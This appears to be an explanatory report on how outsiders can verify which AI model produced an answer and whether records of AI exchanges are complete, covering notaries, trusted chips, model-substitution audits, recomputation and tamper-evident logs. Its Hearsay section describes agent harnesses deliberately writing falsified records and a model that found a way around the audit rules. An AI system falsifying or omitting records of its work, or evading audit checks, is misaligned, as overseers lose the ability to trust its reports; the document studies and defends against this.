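A dishonest notary could help the council fabricate an entire session. Journalists can avoid this risk by acting as the notary themselves, but they would have to be online when the council asked its question. Anyone who checks the attestation later has to trust that the notary was honest and kept its signing key safe. Grigor and colleagues add that their system doesn't stop a user from presenting an old proof as new, or from choosing which answers to reveal.

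TLSNotary suggests reducing the risk by having several independent notaries sign separately. This works for a bank balance, which stays the same between sessions, but less well for an AI's advice. Because the model samples its answers, each notary might witness a different one if the council repeated the question for each of them. The council could instead ask once and then fetch the provider's stored copy through several notaries. This looks feasible, since OpenAI already lets developers retrieve stored responses, and it would let the council notarise an answer days after receiving it. The attestations would show what the provider had on file when the council retrieved the copy.

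Another option is to replace the notary with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that can sign a statement of which software it is running. Peer, a payments service, recently made this change and cut its verification time from about thirty seconds to under one. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026), which says it is not neutral, prefers the cryptographic method. Its main objection to the chip is that users would depend on it to keep their data secret. Grigor and colleagues share this concern, because a chip that relays the messages handles them unencrypted. They recommend this approach mainly for public or less sensitive data. An official asking about military targets would object to this privacy risk, though a council asking about a cracked bridge might not.

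### The ellipse in a model's probabilities

A model's output can also carry a kind of signature that nobody deliberately put there. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, found one in how a model calculates its probabilities. Before choosing each word, the model condenses the text so far into a list of *d* numbers. It rescales the numbers so that their squares add up to a fixed total, which means that the list, read as coordinates, is a point on the surface of a sphere in *d* dimensions. It then multiplies the list by a fixed table of weights to get a score for every word in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. The multiplication stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipse, which is different for each model because each has its own weights.

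Suppose *d* is only 2, and the weights stretch one direction by 3 and the other by 2. Every pair of scores (x, y) from this model then satisfies:

(x/3)² + (y/2)² = 1

The pair (1.8, 1.6) passes, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If someone changes 1.6 to 1.7, the sum rises to about 1.08 and the pair fails. The original pair would also fail for a model that stretches by 4 and 1, where the sum is about 2.76.

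Finlayson and colleagues tried the full-sized version on four downloadable models. The outputs were always closest to the ellipse of the model that produced them, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished one model from a slightly earlier stage of its training.

With any known method, a forger who doesn't have the weights would first have to work out the ellipse from the model's outputs. This takes about *d*(*d* + 3)/2 outputs, which is five in the small example but 8,394,752 for Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model with a *d* of 4,096. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, collecting enough outputs would have cost $1,056 for its smallest available model and about $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For a hypothetical model with 70 billion weights, priced like GPT-4 Turbo, it would have cost more than $16 million.

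The forger would then have to fit an ellipse to all those points. The time this takes grows with the sixth power of *d*, so doubling *d* multiplies it by 64. Extrapolating from small cases, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that it would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-weight model, though they advise readers not to take the figure too literally and can't rule out that someone will find a faster method.

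None of this helps a journalist who has only the council's memo, because the four sentences about the bridge could have come from any model or from a person. The ellipse appears only in the probabilities of all the words the model might have chosen at each step, which most providers don't release. In late 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that did, and only for a few models and through workarounds.

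The verifier also needs the ellipse. Anyone who has it can produce numbers that pass the test, which is the same weakness as the shared key in TLS, so a provider would have to keep it secret. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a law that makes providers deposit their ellipses with a trusted third party, which could test the probabilities if a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied it. But each test covers only one step, so a forger might combine genuine steps into a text that the model never wrote. To prevent this, the researchers propose either keeping a database of everything the provider's models have produced or checking whether each step's probabilities fit the words before it.

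### Asking the model again

A journalist with none of this evidence can still ask the same model the council's question. The wording of the new answer will probably differ even if the council's report is accurate. The bridge answer has 28 words. If the model gave each word an 80% chance, it would produce exactly that text about once in 500 attempts (0.8²⁸ ≈ 0.2%). A mismatch is therefore almost no evidence that the text didn't come from this model, but a long word-for-word match would be good evidence that it did.

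Comparing the advice makes more sense than comparing the words. Suppose the journalist starts out thinking it equally likely that the leader asked the model once and would have reported any answer faithfully, or that the leader had already decided to announce that the AI said to keep the bridge open. After the leader makes that announcement, the probability that the report is honest is *p*/(*p* + 1), where *p* is the fraction of runs in which the model gives this advice.

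The journalist can estimate *p* by asking the model many times. If it says to keep the bridge open in 80% of runs, the probability that the report is honest is 44%, and if it does so in 20% of runs, the probability is 17%. Even if the model gives this advice every time, the probability is only 50%, the same as before the test. Re-asking can make a report much less credible, but it can't show that the exchange took place. If the advice never appears in 100 runs, the journalist can be about 95% confident that the model gives it less than 3% of the time. An honest report of a single run is then unlikely, though the leader may have asked more than once.

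These figures apply only if the journalist can recreate the original conditions, which is often impossible. The council's system prompt may have included an instruction to put traffic flow first, or its software may have attached an inspection report. Even an official sharing feature can leave out relevant text. When someone shares a scheduled task from ChatGPT, OpenAI includes the instructions but not the creator's saved memories, custom instructions or uploaded files, so a recipient who runs the task may give the model a different prompt.

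The provider may also have changed the model without renaming it, or retired it. An inquiry that opens two years after the bridge advice might be able to test only a successor, and a successor's answer is poor evidence of what the older model said.

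## How can anyone know which model produced the answer?

A verifier needs other evidence to establish which model wrote the four sentences about the bridge, because neither a notary's attestation nor a provider's signature can rule out a substituted model.

### The audit of shadow APIs

Companies sell access to their models through APIs, which are connections that let one program use another. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited unofficial sellers that they call shadow APIs. These services claim to pass on answers from well-known models, including to customers in countries where the official providers don't sell, but they don't disclose how they access those models.

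The researchers found the services through the published code of academic papers. Starting from 2,113 papers at two 2024 conferences, they identified 92 projects that used a language model through an API, 21 of them through a shadow API. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, and repeated the search with any new addresses until they found no more. They found 17 services, which 187 papers had used. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17.

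Zhang and colleagues tested three of these services in depth, chosen for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. Each offered the same eight models, giving 24 endpoints (addresses that each claim to serve one model). A fingerprinting tool sent set questions to every endpoint and looked for the closest match among known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. Three more matched the advertised model, but the match was unusually weak. One service charged 9% more than OpenAI's price for GPT-4o-mini, but its answers looked like those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download.

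The gap was largest on medical exam questions. Google's own API for Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of them correctly, while the three shadow APIs averaged about 37%, and the worst scored 47.21 percentage points below Google's. On legal questions, all three trailed the official API by 40 to 43 points. On competition mathematics, one service's version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points below the official one.

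The fingerprinting tool correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services ran the real model but reduced its reasoning before answering, which saves money. Two GPT-5 endpoints, however, matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on the mathematics test. It seems unlikely that so small a model could score that well. The tool can only match endpoints to models in its collection, so these two may have used a stronger model outside that collection.

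In a controlled test with known models, the tool was right 96% of the time. It wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. The 45.83% figure is therefore good evidence that something was wrong at many of these endpoints, but weaker evidence of which model each one ran. The figure comes from three unofficial services in late 2025, not the official providers.

Zhang and colleagues recommend buying directly from official providers where possible. They also ask those providers to offer "lightweight verification endpoints" that would let outsiders check a model's identity, but they don't specify a design. One version might confirm whether an answer came from the provider's model. This would help journalists as well as customers, but the provider would have to keep at least a hash of every answer.

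### Comparing an endpoint with a reference model

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. A tester can ask the endpoint and the copy the same questions. Because of sampling, two answers from the same model will usually differ, so the tester has to compare many answers from each.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used 20 to 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, or up to 250 answers from each source. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the software counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then computes:

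difference = average match within the reference + average match within the endpoint − 2 × average match between them

Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two endpoint answers also match at 12, but a reference answer and an endpoint answer match at only 8. The difference is 12 + 12 − 2 × 8 = 8. If both sources ran the same model, the difference would be close to zero. To test whether 8 could be chance, the software mixes the two sets of answers together, splits them at random and recalculates the difference, many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits produce a difference of 8 or more, it flags the endpoint.

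In simulations, this test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across various alterations to a model. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, spending less than $1 on each. The test flagged 11. A flag doesn't prove dishonesty, because a faulty setting can also change the answers.

The rank-based uniformity test needs fewer requests to the endpoint. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, sent 100 ordinary prompts to the endpoint once each, and ran each prompt 100 times on their own copy of the model. They scored every answer by how unlikely its words were under the copy's probabilities, then ranked the endpoint's answer among the copy's 100 answers to the same prompt. If the endpoint runs the same model, each answer is equally likely to land anywhere in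 the ranking. If the answers cluster near one end or in the middle, the endpoint is probably running something else.

Neither test can settle a dispute over a single past answer, such as the one about the bridge. Even if that answer ranked 97th out of 100 for unlikely wording, it could be genuine, because about 4% of genuine answers would rank at least that high. Only a pattern across many answers is informative, and it describes the endpoint at the time of the test. The provider may have used a different model a month earlier, or may use one for only some requests. If an independent body tested the endpoint regularly, an inquiry could at least learn whether the endpoint was behaving normally in the week the council asked its question.

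If a model's weights are secret, the tester has to use the official API as the reference, as Zhang and colleagues did. This comparison can expose a dishonest relay, but not a provider that substitutes models on its own API.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied when software-only tests fail. The hardest substitute to detect was a quantised copy, whose weights have been rounded to save memory and computing time. Programs trained to tell original models from 8-bit copies by their text were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself usually revealed its family, but not its size or precision. Gao and colleagues' test also did no better than chance when only 20% of answers came from the substitute. Zhu and colleagues' test is more sensitive, but it too failed to reliably detect 8-bit copies of two of their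 three models.

Substituting a very different model is much easier to catch. In simulations, Gao and colleagues' test detected every swap between different model families. A tester would probably notice if the council paid for a leading model and always received a weak one from another company.

Cai and colleagues originally considered the model's word probabilities the strongest software evidence, where a provider releases them. In the revised abstract of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, they now conclude that normal variation between machines defeats this method in practice. They call software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and recommend trusted execution environments.

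### A signed statement from the chip

A trusted execution environment, the protected area of a chip that can also replace a notary, can connect an answer to a specific set of weights. For the bridge question, a typical system would work like this:

1. Before the model starts, the chip computes a hash of the software that it loads into the protected area. This is the measurement. The measured software then hashes the file of weights.
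2. The software creates a new pair of signing keys. The private key never leaves the protected area.
3. The chip signs a statement containing the measurement, the hash of the weights and a hash of the new public key. To do this it uses another key, which the manufacturer vouches for.
4. The software runs the model on the council's question and signs the request and answer with its own private key.
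5. The journalist checks the signature on the answer, checks that the chip's statement names the matching public key, and compares the two hashes with published values for the expected software and model.

Steps 2 and 4 tie the answer to the chip's statement. Without them, a provider could show a valid statement from one machine while using another to answer the question.

The protection slows the model down slightly. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, using a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

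| Measure | Requests at once | Unprotected | Protected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% |

Providers usually handle many requests at once, so the 3% loss in output matters most to them. The figures are from 2025 and cover a small model on one chip. Protecting a model spread across many chips could add more overhead.

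The journalist also needs trustworthy hashes to compare against. For an open model, anyone can compute the hash of the published weights. A company with a secret model can publish a hash without releasing the weights, and later statements would show whether it had used the same file. But unless an independent auditor had examined the file, nobody outside the company could tell whether it was the company's best model or a cheaper one labelled as the best.

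Cai and colleagues note that this approach requires trusting the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. Since 2025, researchers with physical access to servers have broken the protections of several such chips, so a verifier must also trust whoever owns and houses the machine. This is a serious weakness if the council runs the model on its own premises.

### Running the calculation again

Another way to check an answer is to repeat the calculation. Unlike the statistical tests, this works on a single past answer, but only if someone kept the full prompt, the settings and the weights.

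The first obstacle is sampling, but the randomness in a model's answers comes from a formula that starts with a number called the seed. The same seed produces the same random numbers. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use this to check each token of an answer. In the earlier example, the model gave "open" a probability of 70% and "closed" 20% after "Keep the bridge". Its raw scores for the two words then differ by ln(70/20), or about 1.25. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the word with the highest total:

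| Word | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | 2.00 | 0.10 | 2.10 |
| closed | 0.75 | 1.60 | 2.35 |

Here the model selects "closed", although "open" was more probable. A verifier with the same weights and seed should get the same result. If the council's text has "open" at this point, the verifier records a gap of 0.25 between the two totals. If the answer was reported honestly, there should be almost no gaps, and any that occur should be small.

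A second obstacle is that different machines can get slightly different scores from the same model. Computers round off after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100 after each addition and ends with 100. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 makes 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the version of the software and how many requests the machine is handling at once.

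These tiny differences can tip a close choice between two words, which may change all the text that follows. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs with random sampling turned off. *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that the same model, prompt and seed can produce different answers on different chips.

DiFR therefore has the verifier give the model the prompt and the existing answer together, instead of generating a new answer. The verifier then checks which token the model would have chosen at each position, given the tokens before it. This keeps one differing token from throwing off the whole comparison. It is also faster, because the model can process all the positions at once. When the provider had run the model as claimed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

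In the researchers' tests, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a 4-bit quantised copy from the original almost perfectly. Smaller changes, such as rounding only the model's working memory, took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The bridge answer has about 35 tokens, which might be enough to expose an entirely different model, but probably not a quantised copy. With one of the three models tested, the smallest changes were also hard to detect when the provider and the verifier used different chips.

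A provider can make the check more sensitive by saving some of the model's internal numbers along with the answer. *TOPLOC* (2025) compresses them into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so the bridge answer would need about half a kilobyte. In its own tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. Karvonen and colleagues say that its single threshold for all models misses small changes such as quantisation, and their own method detected 4-bit copies from two tokens. Both methods can show that the model processed the text, but not that it chose the words, so a person could have written them.

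Other researchers try to eliminate the variation. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text at full speed, replays it with the additions in a fixed order, and goes back to correct any token that differs. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system in which independent parties repeat a disputed calculation and compare the results. This provides a check that the signatures on EigenLabs' answers can't, but it requires every bit to match.

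Exact matching may need less than that. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that widely used software gave identical results every time when the type of chip, the software versions, the model's format and the number of simultaneous requests stayed the same. The only exceptions came from a few routines for quantised models, because those routines add numbers in an unpredictable order. Most of these conditions rarely change while a service is running. The number of simultaneous requests does change, but recording it takes only one whole number each time the model runs. For a small model with 4 billion weights, Cankaya also reproduced the results of several Nvidia chips bit for bit on an ordinary processor. If this works for the largest models, an auditor could give a yes or no instead of estimating how suspicious an answer looks.

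Recomputation also requires the model's weights, so the provider of a secret model would have to give an auditor access to them and keep old versions. Even a match doesn't prove that the exchange took place. The council could download an open model, choose a seed, and obtain an answer today that passes every check. To show that it had the answer before the collapse, it would still need a signature or another dated record.

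### Proving the calculation without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle remove the need to share the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment to them, which fixes their values without revealing them. After answering the question, it produces a proof that the answer was computed correctly with those weights. The journalist can check the proof without the weights, a special chip or any trust in the provider.

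Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be far easier than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying grids of numbers. Suppose a provider says that

(1 2; 3 4) × (5 6; 7 8) = (19 22; 43 50),

where a semicolon starts a new row. The journalist picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2. Multiplying the second grid by them gives 17 and 23, and multiplying the first grid by those gives 63 and 143. Multiplying the claimed answer by 1 and 2 also gives 63 and 143, so it passes. If the provider had written 21 instead of 22, the journalist would have got 61 instead of 63. For grids with 4,096 rows and columns, a standard multiplication takes about 69 billion small multiplications, but this check takes only about 50 million. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate checks with a similar purpose, and hide the numbers as well.

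Producing the proof is the slow part. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that took 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, the bridge answer would take about 26 hours. They also cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. Its designers report that the proof is under 200 kilobytes, small enough to email. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that zkLLM would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. That estimate may be too high, because a model can process a finished answer in one run, as it does in DiFR.

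Those models are small by current standards, and the figures predate Anthropic's research system FlashProve. An inquiry into a bridge collapse could wait a day, or even a month, for one proof, but a provider that answers millions of questions couldn't prove every answer at these speeds.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking only a small share of requests. The system reduced the provider's output by less than 1%. If a provider substitutes a cheaper model for 10% of its answers, and each check reliably detects a substitution, 44 random checks have a 1 − 0.9⁴⁴, or about 99%, chance of catching at least one. That should discourage a provider from routinely substituting models to save money. But the checks would provide little evidence about the bridge answer unless it was in the sample.

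### What a model's name covers

Even an honest provider can use one name for several different things.

| What can vary | Example | What a verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | GPT-5 as of 7 August 2025, or a later version | The dated version |
| Quantised copy | Weights rounded to 4 bits | A hash of the file that ran |
| Fine-tuned version | A model trained further on old inspection reports | A hash of the new weights |
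| Settings | Less reasoning before each answer | The settings for that request |
| System prompt | "Put traffic flow first" | The full system prompt |

A general name such as "GPT-5" can cover several fixed versions, called snapshots. Quantised copies matter most to organisations that run downloadable models themselves. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most popular collections of such copies on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. None recorded enough for an outsider to recreate a file exactly from the original weights. Someone other than the developer usually makes the copy, so the developer's signature on the original doesn't show that the copy is faithful. Better records could fix much of this. When Liu and Tsai worked out two missing details for four of the collections, they recreated seven of eight files exactly.

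Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, and it can change the model's output on unrelated subjects. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on computer code and found that its continuations of Wikipedia articles changed enough for their test to detect. A council might, for good reasons, fine-tune Llama on its own engineers' reports and still call it Llama. But it couldn't fairly present the advice as coming from the model Meta released.

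The same open model can also behave differently from one provider to another. Karvonen and colleagues mention an evaluation of companies that served Kimi K2, a Chinese model, in which some companies' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference version when the model had to call other software. They also describe a fault at Anthropic that kept Claude from choosing its most likely words and went undetected for weeks. In cases like these, the reported model name may be correct even though the answers aren't typical of the model.

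A hidden system prompt doesn't change the model's weights. Zhu and colleagues' test was good at detecting secret instructions that told a model to ignore its safety rules, but such instructions change a model's answers drastically. A short instruction to put traffic flow first might barely affect most answers while changing the one about the bridge. Even if a chip correctly confirmed that the advertised model had produced the advice, the journalist would still need the system prompt to learn why the advice favoured keeping the bridge open.

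## Can a log show that nothing was changed or left out?

If the council leader asks about the bridge ten times, a signature on one answer doesn't reveal the other nine, but a log of every exchange, in order, might. Suppose the council's software writes each question and answer to a log, and the bridge advice is the fourth entry. The journalist wants to know whether anyone has altered that entry since it was written, and whether any entries are missing.

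### Chaining the entries

Hash chains, which the AEX signing scheme uses to protect streamed answers, can also protect a log. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a log in which every entry stores the previous entry's hash and its own. The software computes each entry's hash from its contents and the previous hash. The first entry uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash. An auditor repeats the calculation from the start and looks for the first mismatch.

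A toy version replaces each entry with a small number. Each new link is the remainder after multiplying the previous link by 10, adding the entry's number and dividing by 97. Suppose the link after the second entry is 68, and someone later edits the bridge advice, changing its number from 71 to 72.

| Entry | Number | Original link | Link after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. School meals | 30 | 31 | 31 |
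| 4. Bridge advice | 71, edited to 72 | 90 | 91 |
| 5. Load calculations and revised advice | 26 | 53 | 63 |
| 6. Bus routes | 58 | 6 | 9 |

The edit changes every later link. An auditor who wrote down the final 6 would notice.

But whoever controls the log can edit the entry and recompute all the later links. They can also cut entries off the end, such as the load calculations and everything after them. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-assisted genome design, explains that the shorter log still passes because every opening stretch of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. Someone outside the council therefore has to hold the latest hash and the number of entries. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise concludes that people still have to trust the operator if the operator keeps the append-only log.

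Signing each entry separately doesn't show that a log is complete or in its original order. Mih (2026) points out in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, a draft internet standard, that someone may delete or reorder signed records unnoticed, because each remaining record can still pass its own check.

### Fixing the date

An outside service can also vouch that a record existed at a given time. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, wanted to give digital files the protection of a scientist's laboratory notebook, whose sewn and numbered pages make it hard to slip in an entry later. In one version, the client sends the service only a hash of the document, rather than a full copy that the service could read or lose. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it, and doesn't need to keep anything. RFC 3161, an internet standard, defines a format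 for such trusted timestamps.

A dishonest service could still sign a false date, so Haber and Stornetta linked the certificates. Each one has a sequence number and contains the hash from the previous client's request. If the council receives certificate 5,012, certificate 5,013, which belongs to another client, contains the council's hash. To backdate the bridge advice after a collapse, the service would have to change certificates that other clients already hold, or invent a chain of fake clients so long that anyone checking it would give up.

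In their alternative, the document's hash selects other users effectively at random, and those users, rather than a central service, must sign the time. If half of all users were willing to lie and the hash selected 40 of them, a forger would have to try about 2⁴⁰, or a trillion, versions of the document before finding one that selected only liars.

A timestamp proves that a text existed by a certain time. The council therefore can't obtain advice the morning after a collapse and date it to the week before, but it can still get a new timestamp for month-old advice. Haber and Stornetta observe that timestamping prevents both backdating and postdating only when it is part of the event itself. For an AI's answer, that would mean stamping it during the exchange.

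### Proving that one entry is in a large log

Checking a hash chain is slow because the verifier has to follow every link from the bridge entry to the latest hash. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents a faster structure for logs whose operator isn't trusted. Crosby and Wallach estimated that proving a particular event was in a log of 80 million events might take 800 MB of data with a hash chain. Their prototype needed 3 KB.

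They adapted the Merkle tree, which hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until only one hash is left. This last hash is the root. A log of seven entries looks like this:

```
                  root
              /          \
        H1234              H567
       /     \            /    \
    H12       H34      H56      H7
   /   \     /   \    /   \
  H1   H2   H3   H4  H5   H6
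```

H4 is the hash of the bridge entry, H34 is the hash of H3 and H4 together, and so on. Changing one word of the bridge advice changes H4, H34, H1234 and the root.

To prove that the entry is in the log, the council gives the journalist the entry and three hashes: H3, H12 and H567. The journalist already has the root and does the following:

1. Hash the bridge entry to get H4.
2. Hash H3 and H4 together to get H34.
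3. Hash H12 and H34 together to get H1234.
4. Hash H1234 and H567 together, and compare the result with the root.

This is an inclusion proof. The journalist doesn't need to see the other six entries. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries (just under 2²⁰) needs about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes, according to the documentation of Quipu-Log, a logging project.

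A consistency proof shows that an old version of the log is the beginning of the new one. Suppose the journalist noted the root, H1234, when the log had four entries. The log now has seven entries and a new root. The council supplies H567, and the journalist hashes it together with the old root. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries have not changed.

If the journalist noted the root after only three entries, the proof needs H12, H3, H4 and H567. H12 and H3 reproduce the old root, and all four hashes reproduce the new one. If the council had since altered the second entry, no value for H12 would fit both roots. The seven-entry tree and its proofs come from the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, which also gives an upper limit on the length of a consistency proof, equal to 21 hashes for a million entries.

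### Different logs for different people

Certificate Transparency is the best-known use of these trees. In 2011 an intruder compromised DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates that identify websites to browsers, and malicious certificates were then issued. According to the encyclopedia article *Certificate Transparency*, Google engineers submitted a plan the next year for public logs of all certificates from publicly trusted issuers. Such logs, called transparency logs, are append-only and designed so that outsiders can detect removed or changed entries. They don't identify bad certificates, so website owners have to check them for certificates they never requested.

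A dishonest operator can still keep two trees. The council could give the press a log in which the bridge advice omits the lorry ban, and give an inquiry a log that includes it. Both sets of proofs would be valid, because each audience would check its proofs against a different root. The press and the inquiry would have to compare roots to discover this. The IETF's standard calls such comparisons "gossip" but doesn't define how to make them.

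Independent witnesses can compare the roots. Each witness stores the last root it saw from a log and requires a consistency proof before it signs a new one. Under *tlog cosignature*, a technical specification, a witness signs to state that, at a given time, this was the root of the largest consistent version it had seen. If there are five witnesses and the journalist's software accepts a root only when at least three have signed it, any two groups of three must share at least one witness. The council could therefore get two conflicting roots accepted only if at least one witness signed both. If the software required four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to sign both.

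Networks of witnesses already exist. The transparency.dev blog post *can i get a witness network* describes one that follows logs for Android software, computer firmware and packages written in the Go programming language, among others. The post lists no log of AI answers. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes building public logging into web certificates.

Setting up a log is not especially hard. Valsorda, who co-wrote that proposal, added one to a small encryption-key lookup service with a 250-line code change. Mih's design might suit a council better than a fully public log, because the log stays on the council's machines and only short signed summaries go to witnesses.

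A log does not prevent tampering. *What Makes a Log Transparent?* (Lavagnino, 2026) describes transparency logs as a way for users to notice problems and respond. Crosby and Wallach point out that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log.

### What a sealed log cannot show

These tools protect an entry only once it is in the log. If the council's software changes "Ban lorries today" to "consider limits on lorries" before making the entry, the hash chain and the witnesses will preserve the altered wording.

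*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that missing entries are just as hard to detect. Suppose the leader claims to have asked about the bridge only once. In one history, this is true and the software logged the exchange. In another, the leader asked ten times and the software logged only the last attempt. The log is identical in both histories, so any test that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both. Accepting the claim would be wrong in the second history, and rejecting it would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is Zhao's third, "undecidable". Signatures and witnesses don't change this, because they would be identical in both histories too.

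A claim that the leader asked only once is easier to disprove than to support. One authenticated record of another attempt would disprove it. To support it, the journalist needs a record that would have captured any other attempt.

### The Hearsay study

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in practice for coding agents. In a coding agent, a model works on a task by asking a program, called a harness, to run commands and edit files. The harness also writes the record of what happened, so it has the same control over the record as the council's software.

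The researchers examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log that the framework wrote about itself, and the other thirteen did not keep even that. A language model did the audit and had to quote the relevant lines of code. A model from another company also found no checkable record in any of the 16, but human annotators did not review this particular finding.

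Next, the researchers added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Records can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one command per reply. When a model sent three at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single command, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of runs, 19 of SWE-agent's 28 records were missing commands the model had sent. A council's software could lose part of an answer in a similar way.

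Dai and colleagues tested whether careful readers can detect that a record has been altered. They made copies of 115 records and removed, changed or added one item in each copy. Three models and a panel of 20 people then judged whether the records had been altered.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
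| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's high detection rate came with many false alarms. If one record in ten were altered, only about 18% of the records it flagged would actually be altered, compared with about 52% for Claude. The researchers deliberately made the alterations hard to spot, so readers might do better with more obvious ones.

Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude doubted 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 faithful ones. All three models also overestimated the share of their evidence that had support beyond the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

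The researchers added a second writer, which keeps its own record of the exchange from outside the operator's software. A logging program sat between the harness and the model and copied everything that passed. Another part recorded which processes ran and which files changed. Software then compared this ledger with the harness's record. Anything found only in the ledger had been omitted from the record, and anything found only in the record had been invented or altered. If the ledger held ten answers about the bridge and the council's log held one, the comparison would report nine omissions.

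| Records tested | Alterations caught | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Third company's model, rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| Held-out records in five formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with later exceptions |

The 64 of 66 result is the most convincing, because the researchers fixed the rules before those records existed. Zero false alarms in 84 records is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. The false-alarm rate on the held-out records is less certain, because the rules have to ignore harmless text that a harness adds itself, and the researchers wrote some of these exceptions after reading the records. A model that knew the rules found one way around them, which was closed with a one-line fix.

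The study covered five harnesses and coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so it doesn't measure how well a second writer would work in a council office, but comparing one question and one answer should be easier than comparing a long coding session. False information in the prompt is a harder problem. In one experiment, the harness sent the model a false report that a failed software test had passed, and the ledger of model traffic recorded that report exactly as sent. The separate record of processes showed that the report was false in all 11 runs in which the test had failed. If the council gave the model false crack measurements, a verifier would need the engineer's original measurements to find out.

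### Who could keep the second record

The provider is an obvious candidate to keep a second record that the operator can't edit, because it already receives every request sent to its models. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every one matched the ledger byte for byte. Such a record may therefore already exist for some exchanges, but the journalist would need access to it before the provider deleted it.

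Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, propose a more formal version, in which the user and the provider both sign a Merkle root that covers all the conversations in an account. When the user asks the model to regenerate an answer, the system adds a branch and keeps the old answer. Ten attempts at the bridge question in one conversation would leave ten branches. In a test with 21 KB of text, the security data added only 0.9% to storage. But users can share a signed fragment of a conversation, and the recipient can't tell from it how many other branches exist. A journalist should therefore ask for the whole conversation, and preferably for proof of what else the account contained.

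Another option is an independent gateway, a server that every request must pass through, whichever provider receives it. A gateway also works when the council runs its own model and has no outside provider. Zhao's proofs assume that the people under audit don't control the team running the gateway. A council's IT department may be independent enough to settle a dispute between two members of staff, but not one between the council and the public, because it works for the council.

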